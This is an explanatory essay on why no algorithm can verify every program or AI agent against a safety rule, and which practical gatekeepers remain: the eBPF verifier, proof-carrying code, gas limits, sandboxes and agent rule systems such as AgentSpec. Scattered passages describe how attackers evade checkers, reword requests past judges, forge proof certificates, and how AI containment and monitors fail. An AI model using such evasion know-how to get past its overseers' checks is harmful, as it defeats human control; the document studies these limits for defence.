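Ordinary programs are often easy to check because the programmers who wrote them had to understand them. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to expect it to end, and a prover can often find the same reason. If the prover can't determine whether the loop ends, the programmer can simplify the loop or put a limit on it.

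Somebody who wants to hide a violation can easily write a program that is hard to check. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program in Pérez-Acle's random sample, but it would miss a program that counts to 200 before the forbidden act. A prover that analyses the code would still find the violation, so the attacker might replace the counting with a search for a cipher key. An attacker who knows exactly which checker to expect can write a program on which it always fails, as Pérez-Acle did with fast checkers.

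A tool's success rate on ordinary programs is therefore useful to people looking for mistakes in their own code, but it isn't the probability of catching a hostile program. PROTON solved 83% of its tasks, but an attacker's chance of escaping it isn't simply 17%, because the attacker can run the same tool in private, try many versions, and submit only one that gets the desired verdict. If the operator refuses to run programs without a verdict, the attacker needs the tool to give a wrong verdict, which was far rarer in the competition than giving no answer.

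Some programs are hard to check even though nobody designed them to be. Software that searches for a proof of a theorem may run until it finds one, and whether it ever stops can be an open mathematical question. A developer can also accidentally produce a misleading program by repeatedly revising it until the checker approves it. Some revisions may remove the fault, while others may only move it somewhere the checker doesn't cover.

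## Whether the proof's assumptions hold for AI systems

Vacuum cleaners and help desks are convenient examples for proofs, but several papers that use such proofs are about weapons, general-purpose agents or superintelligence. The papers' conclusions depend on three assumptions: the AI system can carry out universal computation, the rule being checked is a formal property of the system's behaviour, and the verifier has to judge arbitrary programs. How well each assumption holds varies a lot between AI systems.

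### A robot that must judge an engineer's software

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler wanted to refute the idea that programming the laws of war into a weapon would be enough to make it behave morally. They looked for a choice that has one right answer but that no computer can always get right, even with all the relevant information available.

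In the proof's example, an engineer with a criminal past installs new software to control a set of railway points and hands over the source code. The software might send a trolley onto a track where people are working, perhaps only on a certain date or after certain signals. A robot guarding the engineer must release them if the software can never cause this accident and keep them in custody otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but a robot that always chose correctly could decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given instruction, which no algorithm can do.

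In a harder version, the engineer also promises that the software always finishes quickly, in time proportional to the length of its input. This seems to help the robot, because it excludes endless loops. But the engineer could still have written this, for any machine M:

```
read a series of n signals
simulate M for n steps
if M has halted:  send the trolley towards the workers
otherwise:        send it down the empty track
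```

Every run ends on time, but some series of signals causes the accident if and only if M halts. So if there is no limit on the number of signals, the robot still can't always tell whether the software is safe.

Englert and colleagues conclude that every AI system built on an ordinary computer must fail in some such cases. This means that each robot would misjudge some software, though it may never encounter that software. They accept that these cases may be rare and artificial, and make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

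They also worry that a government might use the theorem to excuse a war crime by its robots as a provably unavoidable exception. The theorem wouldn't support that excuse, because it doesn't show that any particular mistake was unavoidable.

### Standards of conduct, containment and control

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) extends the claim to agents in general. An agent's policy determines its next action from its history of actions and perceptions. A standard of conduct is a set of good histories. Jilk requires that an agent with a good history always has some action that keeps the history good, whatever it perceives next. An agent meets the standard if it always chooses such an action. Using Rice's theorem, Jilk concludes that no algorithm can determine which agents meet a given non-trivial standard.

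Jilk's proof applies Rice's theorem directly to agents, which works only if an agent may run forever without acting. For example, the standard "the first action must not be to open the door" satisfies Jilk's conditions, but if every agent is certain to act, a verifier can check whether an agent meets the standard by running its policy once. Jilk's conclusion still holds for prohibitions that apply indefinitely, as the proofs about robots show.

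Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two functions. The first determines whether running a program R on an input D would harm humans. The second blocks the run if it would, and allows it otherwise. The short switching program shows that the first function can't exist. They then assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans, and conclude that containment is incomputable. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

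The proof's definition of containment is demanding because the second function must allow every harmless run. A system that blocked all harmful runs and a few harmless ones would not meet the definition, although most people would probably call that containment.

Yampolskiy (2020) makes the strongest claim in *On Controllability of AI*, arguing that nobody can fully control advanced AI and that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI". The paper focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier cases. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify and control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe.

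A solution to the hardest case of the control problem would solve the others, but if that case has no solution, many useful systems may still be controllable. An undecidability theorem alone also can't settle whether AI can be controlled, because Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", which isn't a yes-or-no question about programs.

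### A language model with a fixed context is finite

Whether today's AI can carry out universal computation depends on the system around the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Other software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can read at most a fixed number of tokens at once, called its context window. In the simplest arrangement, the oldest token drops out when the window is full.

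If a language model has T different tokens and a window of K tokens, the window can hold T + T² + … + T^K different texts. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) use this to show that such a model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain, a system that moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. They calculated the whole table of probabilities for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, the table would have about 10^9,632 nonzero entries.

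If the software running a language model always picks the most likely token, the output must eventually repeat, as with any finite machine that takes no input. It is therefore decidable whether a given prompt ever leads to a forbidden phrase, although the check could take far too long.

Most of the possible texts are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of realistic ones as T × b^(K−1), where T is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, K is the length of the context window in tokens, and b is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a window of 2,048 and ten plausible continuations, this still gives more than 10^2,051 texts. A verifier also couldn't safely ignore the nonsensical texts, because any user could enter one.

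### What memory and tools add

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B model to an external memory. In each cycle, a simple program fetches a prompt from the memory, passes it to the model, and copies values from the model's output back into the memory, including the name of the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote 15 prompts, one for each state of a small universal Turing machine, and checked that the model responded correctly in every case that could arise. With unlimited memory, the whole system can therefore carry out any computation, although the model handles only one step at a time.

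Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the method of managing the context affects what a system can compute more than the model does. They point out that many earlier proofs of universality let the window or the numerical precision grow with the input. Those proofs are about a family of models, one for each length of input, and not about any single model that a company could deploy. For a fixed model, the results are as follows:

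| What happens when the text outgrows the window | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a short summary | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| The text waits in a queue; the model reads the front, and each new token at the back replaces one at the front | What a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input |
| The model can read and write an unlimited external memory | Anything a Turing machine can |
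| The system can run Python programs | Anything a Turing machine can, whatever the model |

For any one prompt, the queue's length is fixed, so the system is finite and we can decide what it will do. But the railway program needs only about as much memory as its input, so some queue system can run it. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every queue system whether there is a prompt of any length that leads to a forbidden output.

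Two other papers seem to contradict each other. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot perform universal computation if its precision is finite. It can't even do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, because its way of encoding positions eventually repeats and very small numbers round to zero. But *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that the model Llama 4 can carry out any computation with one fixed prompt.

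The difference is that Lewandowski and colleagues store the text outside the model, which reads two symbols at a time and adds one or two to the end. They checked that the model correctly follows all 1,857 rules of a universal system. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols, which lets the text grow without limit. Qiao and colleagues get universality in a similar way, by putting transformers in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools. For any Turing machine, they can construct an agent that simulates one step of the machine per cycle.

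Lewandowski and colleagues also found that untrained networks with random weights can follow the 1,857 rules, given a suitable translation of the symbols. Universal computation is therefore not a sign of intelligence or much reason for alarm.

Real models also make mistakes. Qiao and colleagues tested GLM4.5-air on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. It got 73% right in a single response and 83% as an agent that did one operation at a time. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026), Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler asked four leading models to simulate 116 random Turing machines, and accuracy was lower for machines with more transitions. The proofs require exact simulation, and a model that makes one error in a thousand steps can't be relied on for that.

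This matters little for an agent that can run code, because it can start a short Python program that does the simulation without mistakes. Such an agent can perform universal computation in the same sense as an ordinary laptop, which also has finite memory.

Universal computation is still not enough for the conclusion that Alfonseca and colleagues draw, because a program may be able to simulate every Turing machine and still never use the harmful operation in its language. For the proof to apply to a particular superintelligence, some inputs must make it simulate a given Turing machine M and then cause harm if M halts. Alfonseca and colleagues don't show that every superintelligence would have such inputs.

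### What randomness changes

Language models usually sample tokens at random, but the random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, which is deterministic. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) therefore treats the model and its generator together as a deterministic machine. If the verifier knows the generator's state, random sampling doesn't affect the proofs.

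A model that samples with truly random numbers can output any token, because the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, at least before rounding. Suppose that, whatever the model has written so far, a forbidden phrase has a probability of at least ε > 0 of appearing in the next K tokens. The probability of avoiding it through n stretches of K tokens is then at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. If the model runs forever, it will almost certainly output the phrase eventually. The rule "never output this phrase" is then trivial, because every model of this kind breaks it.

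The wait may be very long, however, and depends heavily on the temperature. Zekri and colleagues measured how long their toy model took to settle into long-run behaviour that no longer depended on the prompt. It took 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and 300 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, it had still not settled after a million steps. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before choosing, which can make some phrases impossible to produce.

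It usually makes more sense to ask how likely a violation is within a given period. For a fixed model and number of tokens, this is a finite calculation, though normally an impractical one.

Randomness doesn't make agents with unlimited memory easier to verify. An agent can ignore its random numbers, so a verifier for all agents that have them would also have to handle every switching program. The halting problem is about deterministic programs, so determinism alone doesn't make verification possible in general, although Yampolskiy suggests that controlling deterministic systems is much easier and "theoretically solvable". The tic-tac-toe program is easy to verify because it is small and fixed.

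### Rules about outcomes in the physical world

The proofs also assume that somebody has stated the rule exactly. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume that ethical and legal requirements are "formally specified", and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a precise programming language can express what counts as harm.

Jilk explains why this is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. A rule about motor commands can be exact, but people mostly care about what the commands cause. A designer therefore needs a model of the world to work out which commands are acceptable. Physicists can make only limited predictions, even about three bodies moving under gravity, and psychologists are much worse at predicting how people will react.

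A designer could specify the rule "never kill a human" by listing forbidden methods, but the list would never be complete. The rule "do not be the cause of a human's death" avoids the list, but somebody has to define "cause".

Jilk also warns against verifying only an agent's intentions. For example, an agent might have an inner program that chooses between "good" and "bad" and always picks "good". That program is easy to verify, but the rest of the agent determines what happens. Jilk similarly criticises designs in which engineers verify the decision-making logic but not the parts that interpret camera images or move a robot's arms.

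This difficulty is separate from undecidability, and either can occur without the other. Anyone can completely check the program of a vacuum cleaner with ten preset routes, but they can't tell from it whether a visitor will trip over the machine. A device that solved the halting problem wouldn't help them predict this. A computer game can define a kitchen and its doorway exactly, but even with a perfect model of physics, no algorithm can decide for every virtual vacuum with unlimited memory whether it will ever leave that kitchen.

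Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, whereas some important properties also depend on how it computes. Fox thinks a contained machine must keep secrets out of its working memory as well as its output, because somebody might read the memory. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, but considers the question open under this stricter definition. Fox also rejects their argument that intelligence is undecidable, and suspects that intelligence depends on speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer would seem less intelligent.

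Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, but the stricter property is also undecidable. A program could simulate M and, if M halts, write a secret into its own memory. As long as the simulation itself reveals nothing, the program is contained in Fox's sense exactly when M never halts, so a general test for containment would solve the halting problem.

### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

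The main dispute is whether a verifier needs to handle arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that engineers study particular programs. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable.

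CSER notes that Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. But engineers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for a reason. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still have unforeseen consequences.

Developers can also use a restricted programming language. A reply in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* mentions languages such as Coq, which accept only programs that are certain to halt. More generally, a developer needs only one useful design with a proof of safety, not a method for judging every design. Undecidability theorems don't rule out finding such a design and discarding any that are too hard to verify.

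Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, while a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a language capable of universal computation. They also point out that about 40 Turing machines with only five states had resisted analysis, and that AI programs are far more complicated.

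That example became weaker in 2024, when an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq. The other part of the argument is also not fully convincing, because a program written in a universal language can still be easy to verify, and working on hard problems doesn't require running every possible program.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue, more modestly and more defensibly, that the confidence people have in everyday software isn't obviously justified for a superintelligence, partly because learning makes its behaviour harder to predict. They agree that smartphone users are right to feel safe for practical purposes, even without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They also accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small amount, though not to zero.

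The first of two better replies to CSER is that developers don't directly choose the program inside a trained network. They choose its structure, training data and training method, and then an automatic search adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them. The result is one particular program, so the theorems don't rule out a proof about it. But nobody wrote it with an argument for its safety in mind, so there is usually nothing to turn into a proof. Jilk adds that a proof about a learning agent has to cover every history of perceptions the agent might learn from, and that developers must redo the proof whenever they change the code. This is a serious practical problem, but it comes from the size and obscurity of the network rather than from the theorems.

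The second reply is that many agents write and run new code. Suppose developers have verified every line of a coding agent that runs whatever script a user supplies. A user can give it a script that simulates M and then deletes a protected file. If memory is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every script whether the agent will ever delete the file. Choosing the agent carefully therefore doesn't rule out arbitrary programs, because users can supply them as inputs. CSER's answer would be not to build such an agent, but that would mean giving up a very useful kind of software. A less drastic answer is to run the scripts without giving them access to the protected file.

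An agent that builds its own successors raises a similar problem, since its developers choose only the first version. Jilk suggests that every successor could be required to contain the same component for blocking forbidden actions. The successors would then need the same kinds of sensors and actions as the original, and it may be hard to tell whether the agent has installed the component properly.

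Whether the third assumption holds therefore depends largely on who chooses the program. A developer can reject a design for being hard to understand. The robot at the railway, an app store, and a company that lets other people's agents into its network all have to deal with programs that someone else chose, but they can still set conditions. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring anyone who makes an intelligent machine to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The robot could then release only engineers who bring a valid proof, although it would sometimes detain an innocent one who couldn't supply it.

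## Guarantees that remain available

The railway robot that demands a valid proof never releases an engineer whose software could cause the accident, but it also rejects some harmless programs. Several systems in daily use make a similar tradeoff. They differ in what they guarantee, who does the work, and which harmless programs they reject.

### What a gatekeeper has to admit

Pérez-Acle analyses this trade for a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides which ones may run. Some programs that follow the rule are required, perhaps because a customer has paid to run them. The gatekeeper succeeds if it admits every required program and no program that breaks the rule. It may admit or reject the other programs that follow the rule.

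Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can admit every required program and no forbidden one exactly when some decidable set contains all the required programs and none of the forbidden ones. If the gatekeeper may leave programs waiting forever, a recognisable set is enough. Given such a set, the gatekeeper runs the set's decider or recogniser on each program and admits the program when the output is yes. Conversely, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set.

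The earlier impossibility proofs cover the case where every compliant program is required. At the other extreme, suppose the only required programs have this form, with any whole number in place of 7:

```
load 7 into the register
return the register
```

Every such program stops after two steps, publishes nothing, never opens the safe and answers every request. It therefore obeys the prohibition, the confidentiality rule and the duty to answer, although no algorithm can decide compliance with any of these rules for all programs. The gatekeeper needs to read only two lines to check whether a program has the right form, so it can admit all of these infinitely many programs and reject everything else.

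Programs that return a fixed number aren't much use, but a bank could treat payment scripts the same way, admitting only those that fill in an amount and an account number in a fixed template.

Making some programs optional doesn't always make the gatekeeper's job possible. Suppose customers can mark any program as urgent, and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program marked urgent. Unmarked programs are optional, but the job is still impossible, because a gatekeeper that could do it would recognise any safe program once somebody marked it.

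Pérez-Acle also measured how many compliant programs a crude list leaves out, using small models with a fixed number of states. The list included a model only if the forbidden act appeared nowhere in it. It included 71.9% of the safe three-state models (about 1,330 of 1,850), but only 47.3% of the safe five-state models. The safe models it left out contain the forbidden act in a state that they never reach, and larger models have more room for such states.

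For confidentiality, a list of models that never publish anything included 35.3% of the compliant models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. For the duty to answer, checking that the model contains no loop was sufficient, and this test rejected no compliant models. An exact method exists for all these finite models, so compliant models are excluded because the lists are crude, not because the problem is undecidable.

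Four widely used methods make the trade in different ways:

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Harmless programs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative verifier | Every admitted program keeps the rule | Authors must rewrite rejected programs | Those that the verifier cannot prove safe |
| Programs with proofs | Every admitted program has a checked proof | Somebody must find the proof | Those that arrive without one |
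| Execution budget | Every run stops within the limit | Metering each run | Those that need more steps |
| Sandbox | The forbidden act never takes effect | Supervising each run | None, if the sandbox recognises the act exactly |

### A verifier that rejects what it cannot prove safe

Linux users can load small eBPF programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A stray memory write in one of these programs could crash the computer or help an attacker take it over. A verifier therefore checks each program at load time, and the kernel runs only those that pass.

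The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's structure and rejects loops and unreachable instructions, though the current version accepts some loops if it can establish that they end. The verifier then follows the possible paths from the first instruction and records what each register could contain. For example, if the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on one path and a maximum of 8 on the other. It permits a memory access only if every value in the recorded range is within bounds.

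The recorded range may be wider than the true one but should never be narrower. This makes the method safe but causes false alarms. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − n bytes immediately after them. The second write can't go past byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800.

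The verifier rejects this program. It records that the second write starts between 0 and 800 and that its length is also between 0 and 800, but not that one number determines the other. Adding the two maximums gives 1,600, which is far outside the buffer.

The verifier also stops analysing a program that is too complex. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it explores at most a million instructions per program.

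Developers spend effort working around these false alarms. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made in popular projects to get programs past the verifier, and confirmed that all the original programs were safe. In 27 cases, the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits, and they had to split one program into seven. In another 22, they changed the source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow.

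The compiler matters because the verifier examines its output, not the developer's source code. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example of correct source code that fails verification because of how the compiler translated it. The error message identifies the instruction where verification stopped, but the program may have lost the information needed for the proof much earlier. The developer then has to find that point by hand.

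The eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs because its check has to be fast. The halting problem isn't the cause, since an eBPF program can run for only a limited time. The verifier's guarantee is also narrow, because a program that uses memory correctly may still pass private data to the wrong person.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it follows the rule, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof. The gatekeeper doesn't have to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof.

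Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a set of changes proposed to the Linux kernel's developers, applies this idea when the eBPF verifier gets stuck:

1. The kernel writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and fails the safety check.
2. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula can never be true.
3. The kernel checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues from that point.

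For the 800-byte buffer, the formula states that n is between 0 and 800 and that the second write ends after byte 800. The proof shows that this write starts at byte n and is 800 − n bytes long, so it ends at byte 800. The formula would therefore require 800 to be greater than 800. The full proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, mostly because it also handles conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

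With such proofs, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. For the kernel to be safe, only the checker inside it, which has about 5,000 lines of code, has to be correct, not the solver, which has more than 500,000.

But Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. It accepted some steps without checking them. It also used a rule for comparing products that holds for ordinary whole numbers but can fail on a computer. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 gives −128 because the largest number available is 127. Cai and colleagues used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as a refutation of any formula. An attacker could have used forged certificates to get an unsafe program into the kernel.

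Keel, their replacement for the old checker, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula can't be true. The proof also covers memory errors in Keel's code. In tests on 1,588 program files, Keel and the old checker led to the same verdicts, with 1,226 files accepted and 362 rejected. Keel was 1.3 times faster overall, and about 99% of certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds to check.

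The guarantee still depends on code that nobody has proved correct, including the part of the verifier that writes the formula and the compiler that translates Keel. If the verifier writes the wrong formula, a correct proof of that formula doesn't show that the program is safe.

### Limits on execution

Ethereum is a blockchain on which users can store programs that many computers then run. Without a limit, a single endless loop could occupy all of them. Each instruction therefore costs some "gas", and whoever starts a run pays for the gas and sets a maximum. If the gas runs out, the computers stop the program and undo its changes, but the user still pays.

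A gas limit guarantees that every run ends, even if no one can predict whether the program would have halted without it. It also makes questions about a single run decidable, although a check that is always right can take about as long as the run itself. However, the limit also stops harmless programs that need more gas than it allows.

The guarantee covers one run at a time. An Ethereum program can store data between runs, so it could simulate a machine M for a hundred steps in each run and make a forbidden payment once M halts. Every run would end on time, but we couldn't tell from the gas limit whether the program would ever make the payment.

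Keel has a similar meter to protect the kernel from certificates that would take too long to check. It sets budgets for time and memory in proportion to the size of the certificate, and rejects the certificate if either would run out. No certificate exhausted its budget in the tests. For the ten largest certificates, removing the meter reduced checking time by only 2%.

### Running the program in a sandbox

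A sandbox doesn't need to reject any program in advance, because it blocks the forbidden act when a program attempts it. We can also build the sandbox into the program. If the rule is never to open the safe, then for any program p, we can write a program p′ that runs p but skips every instruction to open the safe.

The new program p′ is safe whatever p does, and a gatekeeper can detect the added code by checking the program's text. If p was already safe, the added code never skips anything, so p′ behaves exactly like p. A gatekeeper that admits only programs with this added code therefore rejects infinitely many safe programs, but for each of them it admits another program that does the same thing.

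A similar trick works for confidentiality. The added code can give p the value 0 in place of the secret. If p's report never depended on the secret, the report stays the same.

A gatekeeper that admits only programs that answer every request must reject some compliant behaviour, however anyone writes the program. Suppose every answer is a whole number. A machine can list all the programs the gatekeeper ever admits. A new program can then respond to request number n by running the nth program on the list on that request and adding 1 to the answer. The new program always answers, because every program on the list does, but its answer to request n differs from the nth program's. No program on the list therefore behaves the same way as the new one.

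Like any monitor, a sandbox protects only against acts it can recognise and intercept. Recognising and intercepting them is harder for an AI agent that can send emails and run commands than for a program with a single instruction that opens a safe.

### Rules for language-model agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing such interception rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. This one makes an agent ask its user before it sends money to anyone outside the family (the exclamation mark means "not"):

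```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec works with LangChain, a framework for building agents. It can intervene before an action, after the agent observes an action's result, and when the agent finishes its task. It can stop the agent, ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a specified action instead.

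Wang and colleagues first tested human-written rules. They gave a coding agent 750 risky requests covering 25 types of risk, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 attempts. Another 58 attempts belonged to two types of flaw that the agent's code turned out not to contain. Excluding these, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers then reviewed the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

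In tests with a robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent's completion rate was highest, at 79%, for tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid unless the target was on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Like the crude lists for finite models, this rule can block harmless actions that nobody thought to list.

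A self-driving system also obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios once it had suitable rules.

AgentSpec added very little delay. It took about 1.4 milliseconds to read a rule. Checking the rule's condition took 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks averaged 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks averaged 10 seconds. Rules that ask the user take longer because they have to wait for a reply.

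The perfect scores are weak evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar dangers, because people wrote them while consulting descriptions of the tested hazards. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write rules from a tenth of the coding and robot examples, then tested those rules on the rest. They caught 87% of the risky code. For the robot, about 96% of the tasks they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazardous tasks. One rule banned all pouring, and another failed to flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

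Whether AgentSpec gives a proved guarantee depends on the condition that the rule checks. If a rule only checks whether an account number is on a list, AgentSpec can enforce it as reliably as the payment gates that Ray describes. A rule against destructive commands is only as reliable as the test that recognises them. That test may look for certain text in the agent's code, and the agent could write the same command in another way, so the evidence for such rules is statistical.

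### Guarantees that are only statistical

When a gate has to rely on a fallible judge, its operator can still limit how often the gate misses violations. Ray describes a method that uses a sample of known violations to set the blocking threshold. The method guarantees an average miss rate below a chosen level, even if the sample is fairly small.

The guarantee assumes that future violations resemble those in the sample. An attacker who rewords forbidden requests to mislead the judge breaks this assumption. The method may also be able to meet the target only by blocking everything, which is safe but useless.

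According to Ray's survey, some other recent monitors use logic solvers to check the order of actions, some calculate the probability of a future violation, and some use a language model trained as a judge. Most of the evidence for them is measured violation rates.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a proof of concept, instead tries to forecast what an agent will do. A developer defines a list of states, such as "trying to fix the bug", and adds a line of code that logs each move between states. AgentGuard counts these moves to estimate their probabilities. For example, after forming a hypothesis, a bug-fixing agent might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls the other 25%.

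A separate program, a probabilistic model checker, uses these estimates to calculate the agent's chance of success or the number of steps it will probably need. If a result crosses a limit the user has set, AgentGuard can raise an alarm or trigger a response. Koohestani reports no measurements of accuracy or delay, but warns that repeatedly checking the whole model could be slow for complex agents.

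The model checker's calculation is exact, but the model is only an estimate based on past behaviour. Suppose AgentGuard watches the kitchen vacuum for 1,000 cycles, during which M does not halt. The vacuum has never crossed the doorway, so the estimated probability of a crossing is zero. If M halts in the next cycle, that estimate is badly wrong. AgentGuard is therefore better suited to spotting an agent that is stuck in a loop or wasting money than to guaranteeing that an agent will never do something forbidden.

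### Proofs written with AI

Proofs give a much stronger guarantee than forecasts, but they have traditionally taken too much work for most software. AI is starting to change this. The two largest parts of Keel's proof total more than 65,000 lines, and Cai and colleagues developed the proofs with Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers chose the design and the theorems to prove. The AI tools helped write the checker, its C code and the proofs, and also compared the old checker with the new specification to look for bugs.

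Lean checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI tools' reasoning. People still have to read the theorem, because an AI tool could prove a true statement that isn't the guarantee they wanted.

Good design also keeps later proofs small. Keel stores its rules of algebra in a table, separate from the code that applies them. Cai and colleagues added 13 rules with 633 lines of Lean, without changing any of the C functions.

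Keel is a single project, so it can't show how much cheaper software proofs have become in general. But if proofs do become cheap, a gatekeeper can require them from more suppliers without turning so many away. A developer whose program is hard to verify can also ask an AI tool for another program that does the same job and comes with a proof.

Better provers may also certify programs that previously couldn't be certified, as happened with one of the kitchen vacuums once the Riemann hypothesis was proved. They can't certify every safe program, however. A proof checker accepts only proofs in some fixed system, and for any sound checker, Pérez-Acle's construction provides a safe program that has no such proof for an AI tool to find.

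### Wording rules that a finite record can confirm

The wording of a rule can also make it easier to check. Small differences in wording matter when a rule writer follows Pérez-Acle's advice to require something that a program visibly does. An example is the rule "obtain a signed approval before writing to the database".

If the program needs one approval before its first write, a record of its steps can show whether it complied. For example, if the program obtains an approval at step 40 and has written nothing by then, it has complied, whatever it does later.

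If every write needs its own approval, the rule prohibits unapproved writes. A program that has made a thousand approved writes might make an unapproved one next, so no finite record establishes compliance. A program that does nothing complies with this version of the rule but breaks the version that requires one approval.

The rule must also apply to a finite number of runs. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program must call an auditing function on input 0. If it had to call the function on every possible input, no finite record could cover them all.

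Even with the right wording, the gatekeeper may have to wait indefinitely. A program might ask for approval only after M halts, and if M never halts, the gatekeeper will never detect that the program doesn't comply. A deadline solves this, because if the program must obtain approval within 1,000 steps, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for 1,000 steps and then decide.

"Never" and "always eventually" rules need a different solution. Pérez-Acle suggests either accepting a stricter rule that excludes some compliant programs or enforcing the original rule while the program runs. A deadline is another option for duties:

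| Original rule | Easier rule to check or enforce | What the change gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete customer records | Contain no instruction that can delete them | Programs that contain the instruction but never reach it |
| Never write without approval | Send every write through a gate that checks for approval | Some tasks stop halfway |
| Eventually answer every request | Answer each request within a minute | Correct answers that take longer |

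A database owner would probably want several of these rules at once. An approval at the start shows that somebody agreed to let the program run, but it doesn't control what the program writes afterwards, so the owner would still need the gate.
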